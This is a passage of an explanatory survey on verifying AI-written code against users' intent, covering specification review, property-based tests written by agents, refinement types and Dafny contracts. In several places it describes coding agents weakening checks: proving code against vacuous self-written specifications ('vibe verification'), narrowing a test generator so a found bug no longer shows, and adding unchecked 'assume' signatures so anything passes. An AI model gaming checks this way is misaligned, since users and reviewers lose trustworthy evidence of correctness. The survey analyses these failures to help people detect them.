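Translating specifications into plain language did not solve this. Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English text. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. The symbols may not have been the main difficulty. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they found one winning plan, when they needed to check that no losing plan was possible. A reader who approves an incomplete software specification may be making the same mistake, because it is much easier to think of a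 good program that satisfies it than to think of the bad ones.

Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automatic check found a gap. The specification did not require the result to include the common elements, so an empty result would always satisfy it.

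People miss errors in ordinary prose too. *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (2017) describes an experiment in which 41 students wrote test cases from requirements that contained planted errors. One error went unnoticed. About 80% recognised another, but only 47% corrected it in their tests, even though the researchers had told the students what the correct requirements were.

The capture-the-flag task is harder than reading a two-line postcondition, and its participants had no experience of this kind of checking, so the 45% figure does not predict how programmers would do when reviewing their own projects. The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over. Siu and colleagues found signs of it in data from an earlier study of people trained in temporal logic, who had more trouble recognising that a sequence of events broke a formula than that it satisfied one. They suggest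 showing example behaviours next to the specification, or showing several specifications and asking which is right. Both would make the review more like TiCoder's questions, where the user judges a specific case instead of having to imagine everything a rule permits.

### Reviewing intent before the code exists

PDD Kit (short for proof-driven development), a prototype that GitHub Next and Microsoft Research published in November 2026, combines questions with a review. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which people review the intended behaviour before the agent writes the code, and machines then check the code. The tool runs inside Chopin, GitHub Next's planning tool. It reads the existing code, asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and presents choices on "decision cards". It records the answers in plain language in a document called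 an intent artifact, which might include a rule such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." Two reviewers must approve this document.

The parts of the intent that can be formalized become a formal specification for Verus, which checks Rust code by proof. Tests cover the rest, such as code that relies on an outside cryptography library. A language model also looks for gaps and reports them to the coding agent. If the specification contradicts itself, the contradiction goes back to the team as another decision to make.

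Lavaee and colleagues designed the process this way partly to avoid what they call "vibe verification", in which a model proves its code against a nearly vacuous specification that it wrote itself. PDD Kit instead bases the specification on the team's recorded decisions.

The reviewers don't need to know formal methods, so their approval covers only the plain-language intent. The Verus clauses written from it could still mean something different. Reviewers may also approve a wrong statement of intent, as the students and the capture-the-flag participants did. Decision cards should help to the extent that they make people choose between definite behaviours, provided the right one is among the choices.

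Lavaee and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two timelines, in which PDD Kit lengthens the planning stage and replaces a long code review with a short check before merging. The widths in the timelines are "illustrative, not measured", according to the caption, so they don't show how much time is saved.

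## Property-based tests

Approving an example settles what the program should do on one input. With a property-based test, the user judges one short rule, and a tool looks for inputs where the program breaks it.

### The parts of a test

Someone has to write a *generator*, which produces random inputs such as lists of whole numbers, and a *property*, which is a condition on the input and the program's output. A library such as QuickCheck for Haskell or Hypothesis for Python supplies the *runner*, which feeds the inputs to the program and checks the property each time. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the goal as ∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)). In words, for every input x that meets the precondition, the property P must hold between x and the output f(x). The runner only samples from X, so a pass means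 that it found no violation among the inputs it tried. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default.

For the user who wants every copy of a repeated number removed, a test in Hypothesis could look like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 9)))
def test_remove_duplicates(numbers):
    result = remove_duplicates(list(numbers))
    assert result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
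```

The first line is the generator, which makes lists of numbers from 0 to 9. The last line is the property. The function receives a copy of the list, so it can't pass the check by emptying its input, as it could with Lahiri's postcondition.

Suppose the agent wrote a function that keeps one copy of each number. The test might first fail on [7,3,7,9,1,7]. The library then *shrinks* this input by deleting elements and trying smaller numbers, keeping any change after which the test still fails. It could end up at [0,0], where the function returns [0] but the property requires an empty list. This example is short enough for the user to see what the agent misunderstood.

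Most properties belong to one of four kinds. The table gives an example of each for the same user, along with an incorrect function that would still pass the test.

| Kind | Typical use | For removing duplicates | Wrong function that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Sorted output never decreases | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | Always returns an empty list |
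| Round trip | Decoding an encoded message gives the message back | Add two copies of a new number to a list without repeats, and the function must return the original list | Removes pairs but keeps triples |
| Comparison with a reference | A fast algorithm agrees with a slow, simple one | The result equals the one-line version in the test above | None, if the test tries enough inputs |
| Relation between two runs | sin(π − x) equals sin(x) | Reversing the input reverses the result | Returns the input unchanged |

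Only the comparison fully specifies the function, and it does so by containing a second implementation. The reversal rule needs no expected output, yet it rejects the function that keeps the first copy of each number. The list [2,3,2] is the same in both directions, so that function returns [2,3] for both the list and its reverse, but the rule requires the second result to be [3,2].

Tests that check a relation between two runs are most useful when nobody can say what the right answer is. For instance, a prompt to a language model has no single correct reply. Naziri and colleagues describe tests that check whether the reply stays the same when the server running the model handles other requests at the same time.

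### What random inputs miss

If a fraction p of the generated inputs triggers a bug, each run misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, 100 runs find it about 1% of the time and 10,000 runs about 63%. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 runs. Even when a bug affects 3% of inputs, 100 runs miss it about 5% of the time.

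The value of p depends on the generator as much as on the program. If the generator drew five numbers uniformly from a million, only about one list in 100,000 would contain a repeat, and a function that returned its input unchanged would almost certainly pass 100 runs. The test above uses numbers from 0 to 9 because about 70% of five-number lists drawn from that range contain a repeat. However, that range leaves out negative and very large numbers, so a good generator would mix narrow and wide ranges.

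This is the main reason real generators are not uniform. Another reason is that many programs accept only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. A random string is almost never a valid database query, so a test that used such strings would check little besides the error messages.

Naziri and colleagues illustrate both reasons with a test for the database PostgreSQL. The test checks `nth_value`, a function that returns the value in the n-th row of a range of rows. An agent wrote a generator that builds only ranges that don't end before they start, as the manual requires. The generator also draws sort keys from just five numbers and the empty value NULL, so rows often tie. Ties matter because a query can exclude tied rows from the range. The property compares `nth_value` with another PostgreSQL function that lists all the values in the same range. The two functions disagreed on a table of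 three rows, two of which were tied. If the generator had drawn sort keys from a much larger set of values, it would rarely have produced a tie.

matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, takes up a bug in Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` should match all of "zabb", but the library returned only "b". Another programmer had cited this bug as one that a generic random tester missed. matklad wrote a small generator with this kind of bug in mind, and it found a different bug first and then the original. matklad admits that this is a very weak argument, because anyone who already knows the bug can aim at it. The advice that follows from it is still practical. When a bug gets past the generator, the developer should first treat that as a fault in the generator and change it until it finds the bug, and only then fix the code.

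### Agents that write the tests

Developers use property-based tests less than ordinary ones, partly because it is hard to think of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (October 2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues gave that job to a coding agent. They prompted Claude Code to read a Python module, propose properties claimed in the code or its documentation, write and run tests for them in Hypothesis, and decide whether each failure was a real bug. If the agent judged a failure to be a false alarm, it was to revise the test and try again.

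Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent went through 933 modules in 100 Python packages and filed 984 bug reports, at about $5.56 per report. One bug was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers, and NumPy's maintainers merged a fix.

Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 28 (56%) to be real bugs, 16 of which they thought worth sending to the maintainers. They drew the 50 at random from the 80% of reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had itself scored highest, so the share of real bugs among all 984 may well be lower. The two reviewers were not experts in the packages and agreed only modestly before discussing their differences (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

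The study covered only Python libraries, which a test can call directly with ordinary Python values. A year later, Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent on ten much more varied programs: two deep learning libraries, two databases, two compilers, two engines for serving language models, and two Unix system programs. For the databases, compilers and system programs, the agent had to write inputs in the language the program accepts, for example a query or a C program. For each of these three groups, the researchers supplied a small piece of code that ran the program and returned its output, but the agent had to write all the generators and properties.

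They first compared the agent with an older tool, Proptest-AI, which gives a model the documentation and asks for properties and tests, but never runs them. Both used Claude Opus 5 on 30 features of each program. The agent's tests reached more of the code in seven of the ten programs. A sample of 30 distinct failures from each tool contained 9 real faults for the agent and 4 for Proptest-AI, but with samples that small, the difference could be due to chance. If those rates held across all the failures, the agent found roughly 190 real faults and Proptest-AI roughly 170, but a developer using Proptest-AI would have had to sort through twice as many failures to find them.

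For the main bug hunt, the researchers ran the agent on 742 features, let its tests run for an hour on each, and had a model discard likely false alarms. They read each remaining candidate before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3, and had not yet responded to 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which leaves 65 new ones, or about one for every eleven features. Maintainers confirmed new bugs in all ten programs. To avoid counting bugs the model had seen in training, the researchers included an already reported bug only if the report came out after the model's training data ended.

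The low rejection rate reflects the whole process more than the tests alone, since only 30% of the sampled raw failures were real. That 30% can't be compared directly with the 56% from the earlier study, where the agent and a scoring model had removed many false alarms before the review.

Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, so only a test that specified what the result should be could have caught them. In the database ArangoDB, for example, replacing text inside an empty string gave null instead of an empty string. The agent's test found this by comparing ArangoDB with Python's own replace function. According to the manual for the job scheduler cronie, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday, which excludes Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared it with cronie's list of upcoming jobs, which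 included one at midnight on a Monday.

A *fuzzer* also feeds generated inputs to a program, but usually watches only for crashes. Naziri and colleagues compared the agent's tests with specialised fuzzers that ran for 12 hours. On the two compilers, the agent's tests reached 73% to 79% of the code that the best fuzzer, MetaMut, reached. This comparison favours the fuzzers, because they worked on the whole compiler while the agent's tests aimed at 30 features. MetaMut found 23 crashes and another fuzzer found 4. The agent's tests also found 4, none of which the fuzzers had found. The researchers suggest using a fuzzer to supply the inputs and a model to supply the properties.

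Some properties are hard to test, even when the manual states them clearly, because the program's output doesn't show the relevant behaviour. For example, cronie's manual explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie's output doesn't show how it read a given line. The agent tested this indirectly, using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings per file. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line it wanted to test, and cronie gave an error only if it read that line as another setting. A user who wants to check an agent's work through properties may have to ask for software that exposes more of what it does.

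### Using properties to guide the code

The agents in those studies looked for bugs in finished software. Properties can also guide a model while it is still writing the program. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between a coder and a tester, which can use the same model. The tester reads the problem, proposes five properties, and discards any that contradict the examples supplied with the problem. It inserts the rest into the program as assertions and generates 64 test inputs. If any inputs break a property, the coder receives the shortest of them, along with the wrong output and the broken property, and revises the code. The loop runs up to five times.

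He and colleagues compared this with methods that rely on example tests or on having the model debug its own code. The gain was largest on competition problems. On the CodeContests benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42% of problems at the first attempt, 44% with a method that picks among programs using example tests the model wrote, 50% with the best debugging method, and 56% with properties. Across six models, properties outperformed the best alternative by about 4 to 6 percentage points on CodeContests and 1.5 to 3.6 on LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems. These models are now old, and they had little room to improve on easier problems.

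Those comparisons can't show how much the properties contributed, because the methods differ in more than the kind of test. A smaller experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. The model had one chance to repair each program that had failed a known example. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, the share solved rose from 28% to 32% when the model saw the input with the right and wrong outputs, and to 36% when it saw the same failure described as a broken property. The quality of the properties also matters. In a step-by-step test of the full system with the model DeepSeek-R1-32B, adding properties raised the score by only 1.3 points, and discarding the bad ones raised it by another 3.1.

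He and colleagues argue that properties also help keep a model from repeating its own mistake in the test, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63 but wrote a property that correctly told right solutions from wrong ones for 87. On the 34 hardest, it solved 11 and wrote a good property for 26. These results are good evidence about errors in working out a solution but much weaker evidence about misread requests, because contest problems state exactly what a solution must do.

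The generated inputs also missed some bugs. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with the property loop repaired 54% of the programs that had failed at first, compared with 23% with a loop that used only the known examples. It repaired 77% when He and colleagues used all the benchmark's hidden tests as feedback. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes and improves ordinary tests along with the code, and many of the remaining failures likewise occur because the generated tests don't expose a defect.

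### When reading the code works better

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives some evidence against relying on generated inputs. The study tested four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs, in which software breaks one of its own implicit rules, usually without crashing. It concluded that the simplest methods worked best.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and an image library. The researchers gave the model only the source code in one set of trials, and in the other they also told it which invariant the bug violated.

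| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the invariant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would make the program take each path. When given the invariant, the model in those trials found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two of them.

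None of the four methods was called property-based testing. In the trials where the model knew the invariant, it had a written rule to use with any method, but it is unclear whether the fuzzing runs checked that rule automatically. A bug counted as found when the model submitted an input on which the repaired and unrepaired programs gave different results, so the scoring didn't use a property either. Outside an experiment, nobody has the repaired program, so someone still needs a rule to tell which results are wrong.

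The study is therefore weak evidence against writing properties down. When the researchers supplied the invariant, review found nearly twice as many bugs and informal proof found more than twice as many. Part of that increase must come from the hint itself, because the researchers supplied the rule that the bug broke, while a developer would have to consider many rules without knowing which one matters. Fuzzing's poor results are more worrying for property-based tests, which also depend on generated inputs. A model that reads the code can work out which unusual input would expose a bug, but a random generator may never produce that input.

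Generated inputs still find bugs that reading the code misses. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares six months of results from two tools that Google uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. A system built on a language model found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of about 25%. Separate experiments suggested that the overlap could be nearer 60%, but even then each tool could find a substantial number of bugs that the other could not. An agent could also use what it learns from reading the code to write a better generator, much as the agent that tested PostgreSQL made sure its rows would tie.

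### When the test is wrong

A test raises a false alarm when it checks something the program never promised. Anthropic says it directed the agent in the study of Python packages to look for properties in type annotations, documentation, function names and comments. Partly because of its name, the agent assumed that `LookupDict`, in a popular library for web requests, should behave like an ordinary Python dictionary. It doesn't, and a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to. Another test checked that a function for calculating the date of Easter always returned a Sunday. The test failed for the Julian calendar, and Maaz and colleagues reported this as a bug. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, though they agreed that it was confusing.

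A false alarm in a bug report wastes some of a maintainer's time. If a coding agent is revising a program until its tests pass, a false alarm may lead it to break correct code, which is a good reason to check properties against known examples first, as He and colleagues do. Even a real bug may not matter much. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondering whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were important.

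Other faults make a test pass when it should fail. The PostgreSQL test discards any query that the server rejects, so it can't detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid query. A similar test for the Clang compiler discards programs that fail to compile. The agent's prompt also instructs it to leave out some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones if it can't generate exactly the valid set. This reduces false alarms, but the omitted inputs may be the difficult ones.

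An agent can also narrow the generator after it has found a bug. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges data, the agent reported a failure that occurs when there are no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generates that case, so anyone who ran the test without reading the report would see it pass. This weakens the test just as a stricter precondition would. Naziri and colleagues recommend that these tools record which inputs they exclude.

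A test will also pass if the agent copied the property, including any mistakes, from the code being tested. Naziri and colleagues had models trace where the properties in 500 of the agent's tests came from. The models attributed 78% of the properties to documentation and 14% to code. For the engines that serve language models, the share from code was 38%.

Those were established programs with manuals that people had written and used. When an agent writes a new program, it often writes the documentation too, so a property taken from the documentation can repeat the agent's misreading as easily as one taken from the code.

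## Refinement types

A refinement type is checked against every possible input before the program runs, whereas a property-based test tries only some of them. But the rule in the type has to be simple enough for an SMT solver to decide automatically.

The type `{v:Int | v > 0}` contains every integer v greater than 0. The part before the bar gives an ordinary type, and the part after it is the *refinement*, a condition that narrows that type. A refinement on a function's argument acts as a precondition, and one on its result acts as a postcondition. For instance, a division function of type `Int -> {v:Int | v > 0} -> Int` accepts any integer as its first argument but only a positive integer as the divisor.

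### From types to logic

Programs often pass a value of one refined type to a function that requires another. *Lava* (Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dividing 42 by a number x that is known to be greater than 5. The checker has to decide whether `{x:Int | 5 < x}` is a *subtype* of `{x:Int | 0 < x}`, meaning that every value of the first type also belongs to the second. This is true exactly when 5 < x implies 0 < x.

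The type {x:B | p} is a subtype of {x:B | q} if p ⇒ q holds for every x, given whatever else the checker knows at that point in the program. The SMT solver looks for a counterexample, a value that makes p true and q false. If there is none, the checker accepts the code.

Refinement types are most commonly used to keep a program from reading outside an array. *Bounding Vectors* (2013), a tutorial for the checker Liquid Haskell, gives the lookup function a type that permits only valid positions. The two functions below use such a lookup function, called `at`. Inside refinements, `vlen xs` stands for the length of the array `xs`, and the type of `length` specifies that it returns this number.

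```haskell
{-@ at :: xs:Vector Int -> {i:Int | 0 <= i && i < vlen xs} -> Int @-}

good xs i = if 0 <= i && i <  length xs then at xs i else 0
bad  xs i = if 0 <= i && i <= length xs then at xs i else 0
```

Here n is the length of the array. In `good`, the program reaches the lookup only when 0 ≤ i and i < n, which is what `at` requires, so the implication holds and the checker accepts the function. In `bad`, the checker has only the facts 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n. The solver finds a counterexample, i = 3 and n = 3, which satisfies both facts but not i < n, so the checker rejects the function. Positions count from 0, so an array of three elements has no position 3.

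A rejection doesn't always mean that the program would fail. The tutorial also has a function that looks up a position without first checking that it is valid. Liquid Haskell rejects this function even if every caller passes a valid position. The programmer can fix this by putting the same condition in the function's signature, and Liquid Haskell then checks each caller instead.

### Finding the missing annotations

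Writing a refinement for every variable would be tedious, and loops would need the most work. *Liquid types* are refinement types whose conditions come from a restricted logic, so the checker can infer many of them. The checker gives each missing refinement a placeholder, collects the implications it must satisfy, and searches a finite set of simple conditions for a combination that satisfies them all.

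*FLUX* (Lehmann, Geller and colleagues, 2022) brought this to Rust. One of its examples builds an array of n zeros. It starts with an empty array and a counter i at 0, and while i < n it appends a zero and adds one to i. The signature specifies an array of length exactly n, but nobody has written down what stays true during the loop. Suppose the checker has four candidate conditions, where len is the array's current length.

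| Candidate | Before the loop | After each pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| i < n | False if n is 0 | – | Dropped |
| len = n | False unless n is 0 | – | Dropped |
| i ≤ n | True | Still true, since a pass starts only if i < n | Kept |
| len = i | True | Still true, since both grow by one | Kept |

When the loop ends, i < n is false. Together with i ≤ n, this gives i = n. Since len = i, len = n, as the signature requires.

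When a Rust program changes a variable, any type that describes the variable's value has to change too. After `x += 1`, Flux changes the type of x from "equal to n" to "equal to n + 1". This is safe because Rust's ownership rules prevent other parts of the program from making changes to x that the checker can't track.

Lehmann and colleagues compared Flux with Prusti, a Rust verifier that uses fuller contracts, mainly on checking that array indexes stay in bounds. Flux needed about half as many lines of specification and ran about ten times faster. Prusti's loop annotations averaged 9% of the size of the code and reached 24%, while Flux needed none. The comparison covers tasks that suit Flux, and Prusti can prove properties that Flux can't express.

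*Gradual Liquid Type Inference* (2018) points out that the standard inference method analyses the whole program at once and needs annotations on its top-level functions, which makes it unsuitable for libraries. In *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference*, Aebi and Furia (2026) still see the work of writing annotations as the main limit on adoption. Their system, Ranger, focuses on integer ranges and usually needs annotations only on function signatures. If it can't prove that a position is in range, the programmer can add `!!` to postpone the check until the program runs.

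### Signatures written by a model

Someone still has to write the signatures, and *Neurosymbolic Modular Refinement Type Inference* (Sakkas, Sahu et al., 2025) uses a language model to do it. The model proposes refinement types for the functions in a Haskell package, and Liquid Haskell checks whether the code satisfies them. Experts had needed days to weeks to annotate the three test packages, whose refinements enforce properties ranging from the structure of data to low-level memory safety. Using a fine-tuned StarCoder model with only 3 billion parameters, the system annotated up to 94% of the functions in a few hours.

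When Liquid Haskell accepts a program, the code agrees with its annotations. Whether this is evidence that the code does what the user wants depends on where the requirement came from. Memory safety is the favourable case because the rule for array access is fixed. Suppose a helper function returns a position that its caller uses to read an array. If the model gives the helper's result the plain type `Int`, the helper passes but the caller fails, because the checker can't show that the position is in range. This pushes the model towards useful annotations, but not everywhere. The model could give a function a precondition that no input meets, and the function's body would then pass whatever it did. The error would appear only when other checked code called the function.

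Nothing similar pushes the model towards what the user meant by "remove duplicates". As with ClassInvGen's invariants, annotations that a model derives from existing code can repeat that code's misreading of the request, so they are better suited to protecting working code from later changes.

Type signatures that people write themselves can also miss a difference between a program's description and its code. Aebi and Furia illustrate Ranger with a program that turns numbers into points on a grid. In their description, the y coordinate is the lowest eight bits of each number, but the code uses the remainder after dividing the number by the grid's height. For the number 300 and a height of 100, the description gives 44 and the code gives 0. Both answers satisfy the types, which require y to be between 0 and 99. The description may just be loosely worded.

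### A bug that fits its signature

*Refinement-Types Driven Development* (Domínguez and Spiwack, 2025) describes a case where the programmers knew what they wanted and still wrote a signature that let a bug through. Domínguez and Spiwack think refinement types could make ordinary programming easier. They tested this on a routine compiler task, replacing a variable in a piece of code with something else.

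The function λx.y accepts x and returns y. If the compiler has to replace y with an outside variable also called x, simply swapping the letters gives λx.x, which returns the function's own argument instead of the outside variable. Programmers call this mistake *variable capture*. A correct routine first renames the function's own variable to z, so the substitution gives λz.x.

Domínguez and Spiwack's signature requires the result's *free variables*, those that refer to something outside the expression, to belong to a given set called the scope. Here the scope contains only x. The correct answer, λz.x, meets this requirement because its only free variable is x, but the wrong answer, λx.x, also meets it because it has no free variables. When they deliberately removed the renaming step, Liquid Haskell reported no error.

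They had wanted to enforce a rule about how the routine works, namely that it must never add a name that is already in the scope. They describe this as "a kind of temporal invariant", which is awkward to state in Liquid Haskell's logic. They used an *abstract type* instead, an ordinary Haskell feature that hides data behind a few approved functions. They allowed only one function to extend the scope, and it always checks the name and replaces it if necessary.

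A stronger postcondition should also reject the bug. It would require the result to have exactly the free variables that a correct replacement leaves, here x, rather than any subset of the scope. This postcondition would probably take more work to prove, and it would still accept some wrong programs. Domínguez and Spiwack mention a routine that follows all their scoping rules but turns "x applied to y" into "y applied to x", which has the same free variables.

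### Claims the checker takes on trust

The same study shows how unproved claims enter a checked program. The compiler routine needs a function that produces an unused name. Liquid Haskell can't easily prove that the name is unused, because it has too little information about one of the library functions this function calls. Domínguez and Spiwack therefore put the keyword `assume` in front of the name-producing function's signature. The checker then relies on that signature everywhere without comparing it with the code. If someone rewrote the function to return the same name every time, the program would still pass.

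Liquid Haskell's documentation labels signatures marked `assume` "Unchecked", and they are often reasonable. The signature that links `length` to an array's real length in *Bounding Vectors* is one of them. In a second, larger example, Domínguez and Spiwack assumed the signature of a central function because a bug in Liquid Haskell kept them from checking it. An agent that may add `assume` wherever a proof fails can make almost anything pass, though someone reviewing its work can at least search for the keyword easily.

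Contradictions cause the same problem and are harder to spot. A contradictory assumption implies every conclusion, so every check that uses it succeeds. *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who added a new definition to the logic and saw every property in the program suddenly pass. The developer then found that the definition contradicted another one.

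The solver's arithmetic can also differ from the computer's. An absolute-value function returns n if n is positive and −n otherwise, so over the whole numbers its result is never negative. But the smallest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648, and its negation is one too large to fit in 32 bits. Lehmann and colleagues note that Flux can check for such overflows, though their examples leave this to a run-time check. According to Rothgang and colleagues, Liquid Haskell leaves overflow undefined.

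The trusted base also includes the tools. For Liquid Haskell, these include the Haskell compiler, the refinement checker and the SMT solver. Rothgang and colleagues built Lava to reduce the need to trust them. It translates a checked Haskell program into Rocq, a proof assistant, which rechecks the proofs. They tried it on eight programs, and it supports only part of Liquid Haskell.

### What programmers struggled with

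Gamboa and colleagues interviewed and observed 19 developers to find out why so few people use liquid types. Twelve were new to Liquid Haskell and worked through a tutorial of up to two hours. The other seven had used it before and each presented one of their own projects. The researchers identified nine barriers, including difficult installation, slow checking and unfamiliarity with proofs. All seven experienced users complained about the error messages. One summed up a typical message as "5 is not less than 4", which was true but didn't help find the cause.

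Deciding what to specify was hard as well. In a pilot session, finding the right invariant for one exercise took more than 30 minutes, so Gamboa and colleagues removed the exercise. In another exercise, participants wrote a signature for removing the first item from a queue. One participant's signature required only that the new queue be shorter than the old one, rather than exactly one item shorter, so a function that emptied the whole queue would satisfy it. Several participants only noticed that their postconditions were too weak when they saw the solutions. Another had realised that a failed check meant something needed fixing, but a passed check might only mean that the specification was too permissive.

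The study was small, used an older version of the tool, and wasn't designed to measure how common each problem is. Still, coding agents seem likely to help with some of these barriers more than others. An agent can install the tool, read long error messages, try again many times, and write proofs. Domínguez and Spiwack report that AI code completion largely wrote one of their proofs, a routine argument that a property survives when a scope grows. Nobody has to judge how such a proof is written, because any proof the checker accepts will do. Someone does have to judge a signature, because the checker will also accept a weak one.

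Users don't have to refine a whole program at once. Domínguez and Spiwack left one complicated function without a refined signature until almost the end of their project, though this meant they had no guarantee for the whole program. A user could start similarly, with a few short signatures where a mistake would do most harm. Problems with the tools may still slow users down. Domínguez and Spiwack ran into 18 bugs in Liquid Haskell's tooling, waited three minutes for it to check their larger example, and concluded that it is not ready for widespread use.

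### Ordinary types and coding agents

Ordinary types give a weaker form of the same protection. In *type-constrained decoding*, a checker tests the model's output as it is generated and blocks any next piece of text that could not lead to a well-typed program. In *LACUNA* (2026), a running Scala program leaves a gap for a value of a known type, an agent writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks the code before it runs. Both methods can stop an agent from returning text where the program needs a number, but neither would detect a misreading of "remove duplicates", because both versions of the function take and return a list of numbers.

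Refinement types could make such methods stricter. *SYSERTSKITE* (2024), a research poster, proposes using them with an SMT solver to filter a model's output during generation, so that the filter could enforce some of the program's meaning as well as its form.

Published tests of current coding agents with refinement types are hard to find. The result from Sakkas and colleagues comes from a small model that annotated existing packages, so it is weak evidence about whether refinement types help when an agent writes new software from a request. A useful experiment would give the same agent the same requests with tests only, with signatures that the user has approved, and with signatures that the agent writes itself. Researchers would then run held-out tests on the programs and ask the users to judge them. They would also need to count the assumptions the agent added and the time users spent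 on the signatures, because unproved assumptions or extra human work could explain a gain in correctness.

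## Contracts and proofs in verification-aware languages

A refinement type can only use a logic that a solver can decide without help. *Verification-aware languages*, which have contracts and proof checking built in, let a programmer state almost any requirement about a function's inputs and outputs, but someone has to supply the parts of the proof that the tool can't find. Specialists used to write these parts, and language models now do much of this work.

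### The largest number in an array

A user who wants the largest number in an array could get this program in Dafny:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall p :: 0 <= p < a.Length ==> m >= a[p]
  ensures exists p :: 0 <= p < a.Length && m == a[p]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall p :: 0 <= p < i ==> m >= a[p]
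    invariant exists p :: 0 <= p < i && m == a[p]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array must not be empty. The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions that no element is larger than the result m and that m occurs in the array. The second postcondition was missing from the specification that Huang and colleagues describe. With both, every non-empty array has exactly one valid answer. Dafny also prevents a method from changing an array unless a `modifies` clause in its contract allows it, so an agent can't satisfy the postconditions by filling the array with zeros and returning 0.

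The three `invariant` lines are for the verifier. Like Flux, Dafny checks that invariants hold before the loop and that each pass preserves them, but in Dafny someone has to write them. After the loop, Dafny can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop has ended to prove anything about `i` and `m`.

From the program and its annotations, Dafny produces the conditions below, where n is the array's length.

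| What Dafny checks | What it knows | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| a[0] exists | n > 0 | 0 < n |
| The invariants hold before the loop | n > 0, i = 1, m = a[0] | 1 ≤ i ≤ n, none of the first i elements exceeds m, and m is one of them |
| a[i] exists | 1 ≤ i ≤ n, i < n | 0 ≤ i < n |
| A pass preserves the invariants | The invariants, i < n, and the new m is the larger of m and a[i] | The same invariants for i + 1 and the new m |
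| The loop ends | The invariants, i < n | n − i gets smaller and never falls below 0 |
| The postconditions hold | The invariants, i ≥ n | No element exceeds m, and m occurs in the array |

Most of the proof shows that each pass through the loop preserves the invariants. The first i elements are no larger than the old m, and the new m is at least as large as both the old m and a[i], so none of these elements exceeds the new m. If m changed, it now equals a[i]. Otherwise, it still equals an earlier element. When the loop ends, i ≤ n and i ≥ n imply i = n, so the first i elements are the whole array.

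If the SMT solver finds that no values make a row's middle column true and its right column false, the row's condition holds for arrays of every length.

If the agent had written `while i < a.Length - 1`, the loop would stop one element early. For the array [3,5] it would never run, the method would return 3, and the postcondition check would fail. Deleting the third invariant makes the same check fail, although the program is still correct. The solver can then assume only that no element exceeds m, so it can propose m = 100 as a counterexample. In both cases Dafny reports a postcondition that it could not prove, and the agent has to work out whether the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete.

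### Solvers and written proofs

Verus applies the same method to Rust programs. A developer writes contracts and invariants next to the ordinary code, and the compiler leaves them out of the compiled program. Rust's integers have a fixed size, unlike Dafny's `int`, so Verus also requires proof that a sum can't overflow.

The F\* language also tries to have a solver do the proving. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that this works for simple cases, but that it is easy to write something that keeps the solver running for hours with no sign of whether it will finish. Regular users develop a "sixth sense" for what the solver will accept and write their programs around it. The Dafny team acknowledges in *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) that when Dafny's solver gets stuck, the user has to add invariants and assertions, which takes a knowledge of logic that most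 developers don't have.

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, in which a person or a model writes the proof as explicit steps and a small program called the *kernel* checks it. In Lean, the theorem about `Max` would be that for every non-empty list, no element exceeds the result and the result is in the list. A typical proof uses induction. The proof is easy for a list with one element. For a longer list, the maximum is the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest, and the proof may assume that the theorem already holds for the rest. It then handles two cases, depending on which of those two numbers is larger.

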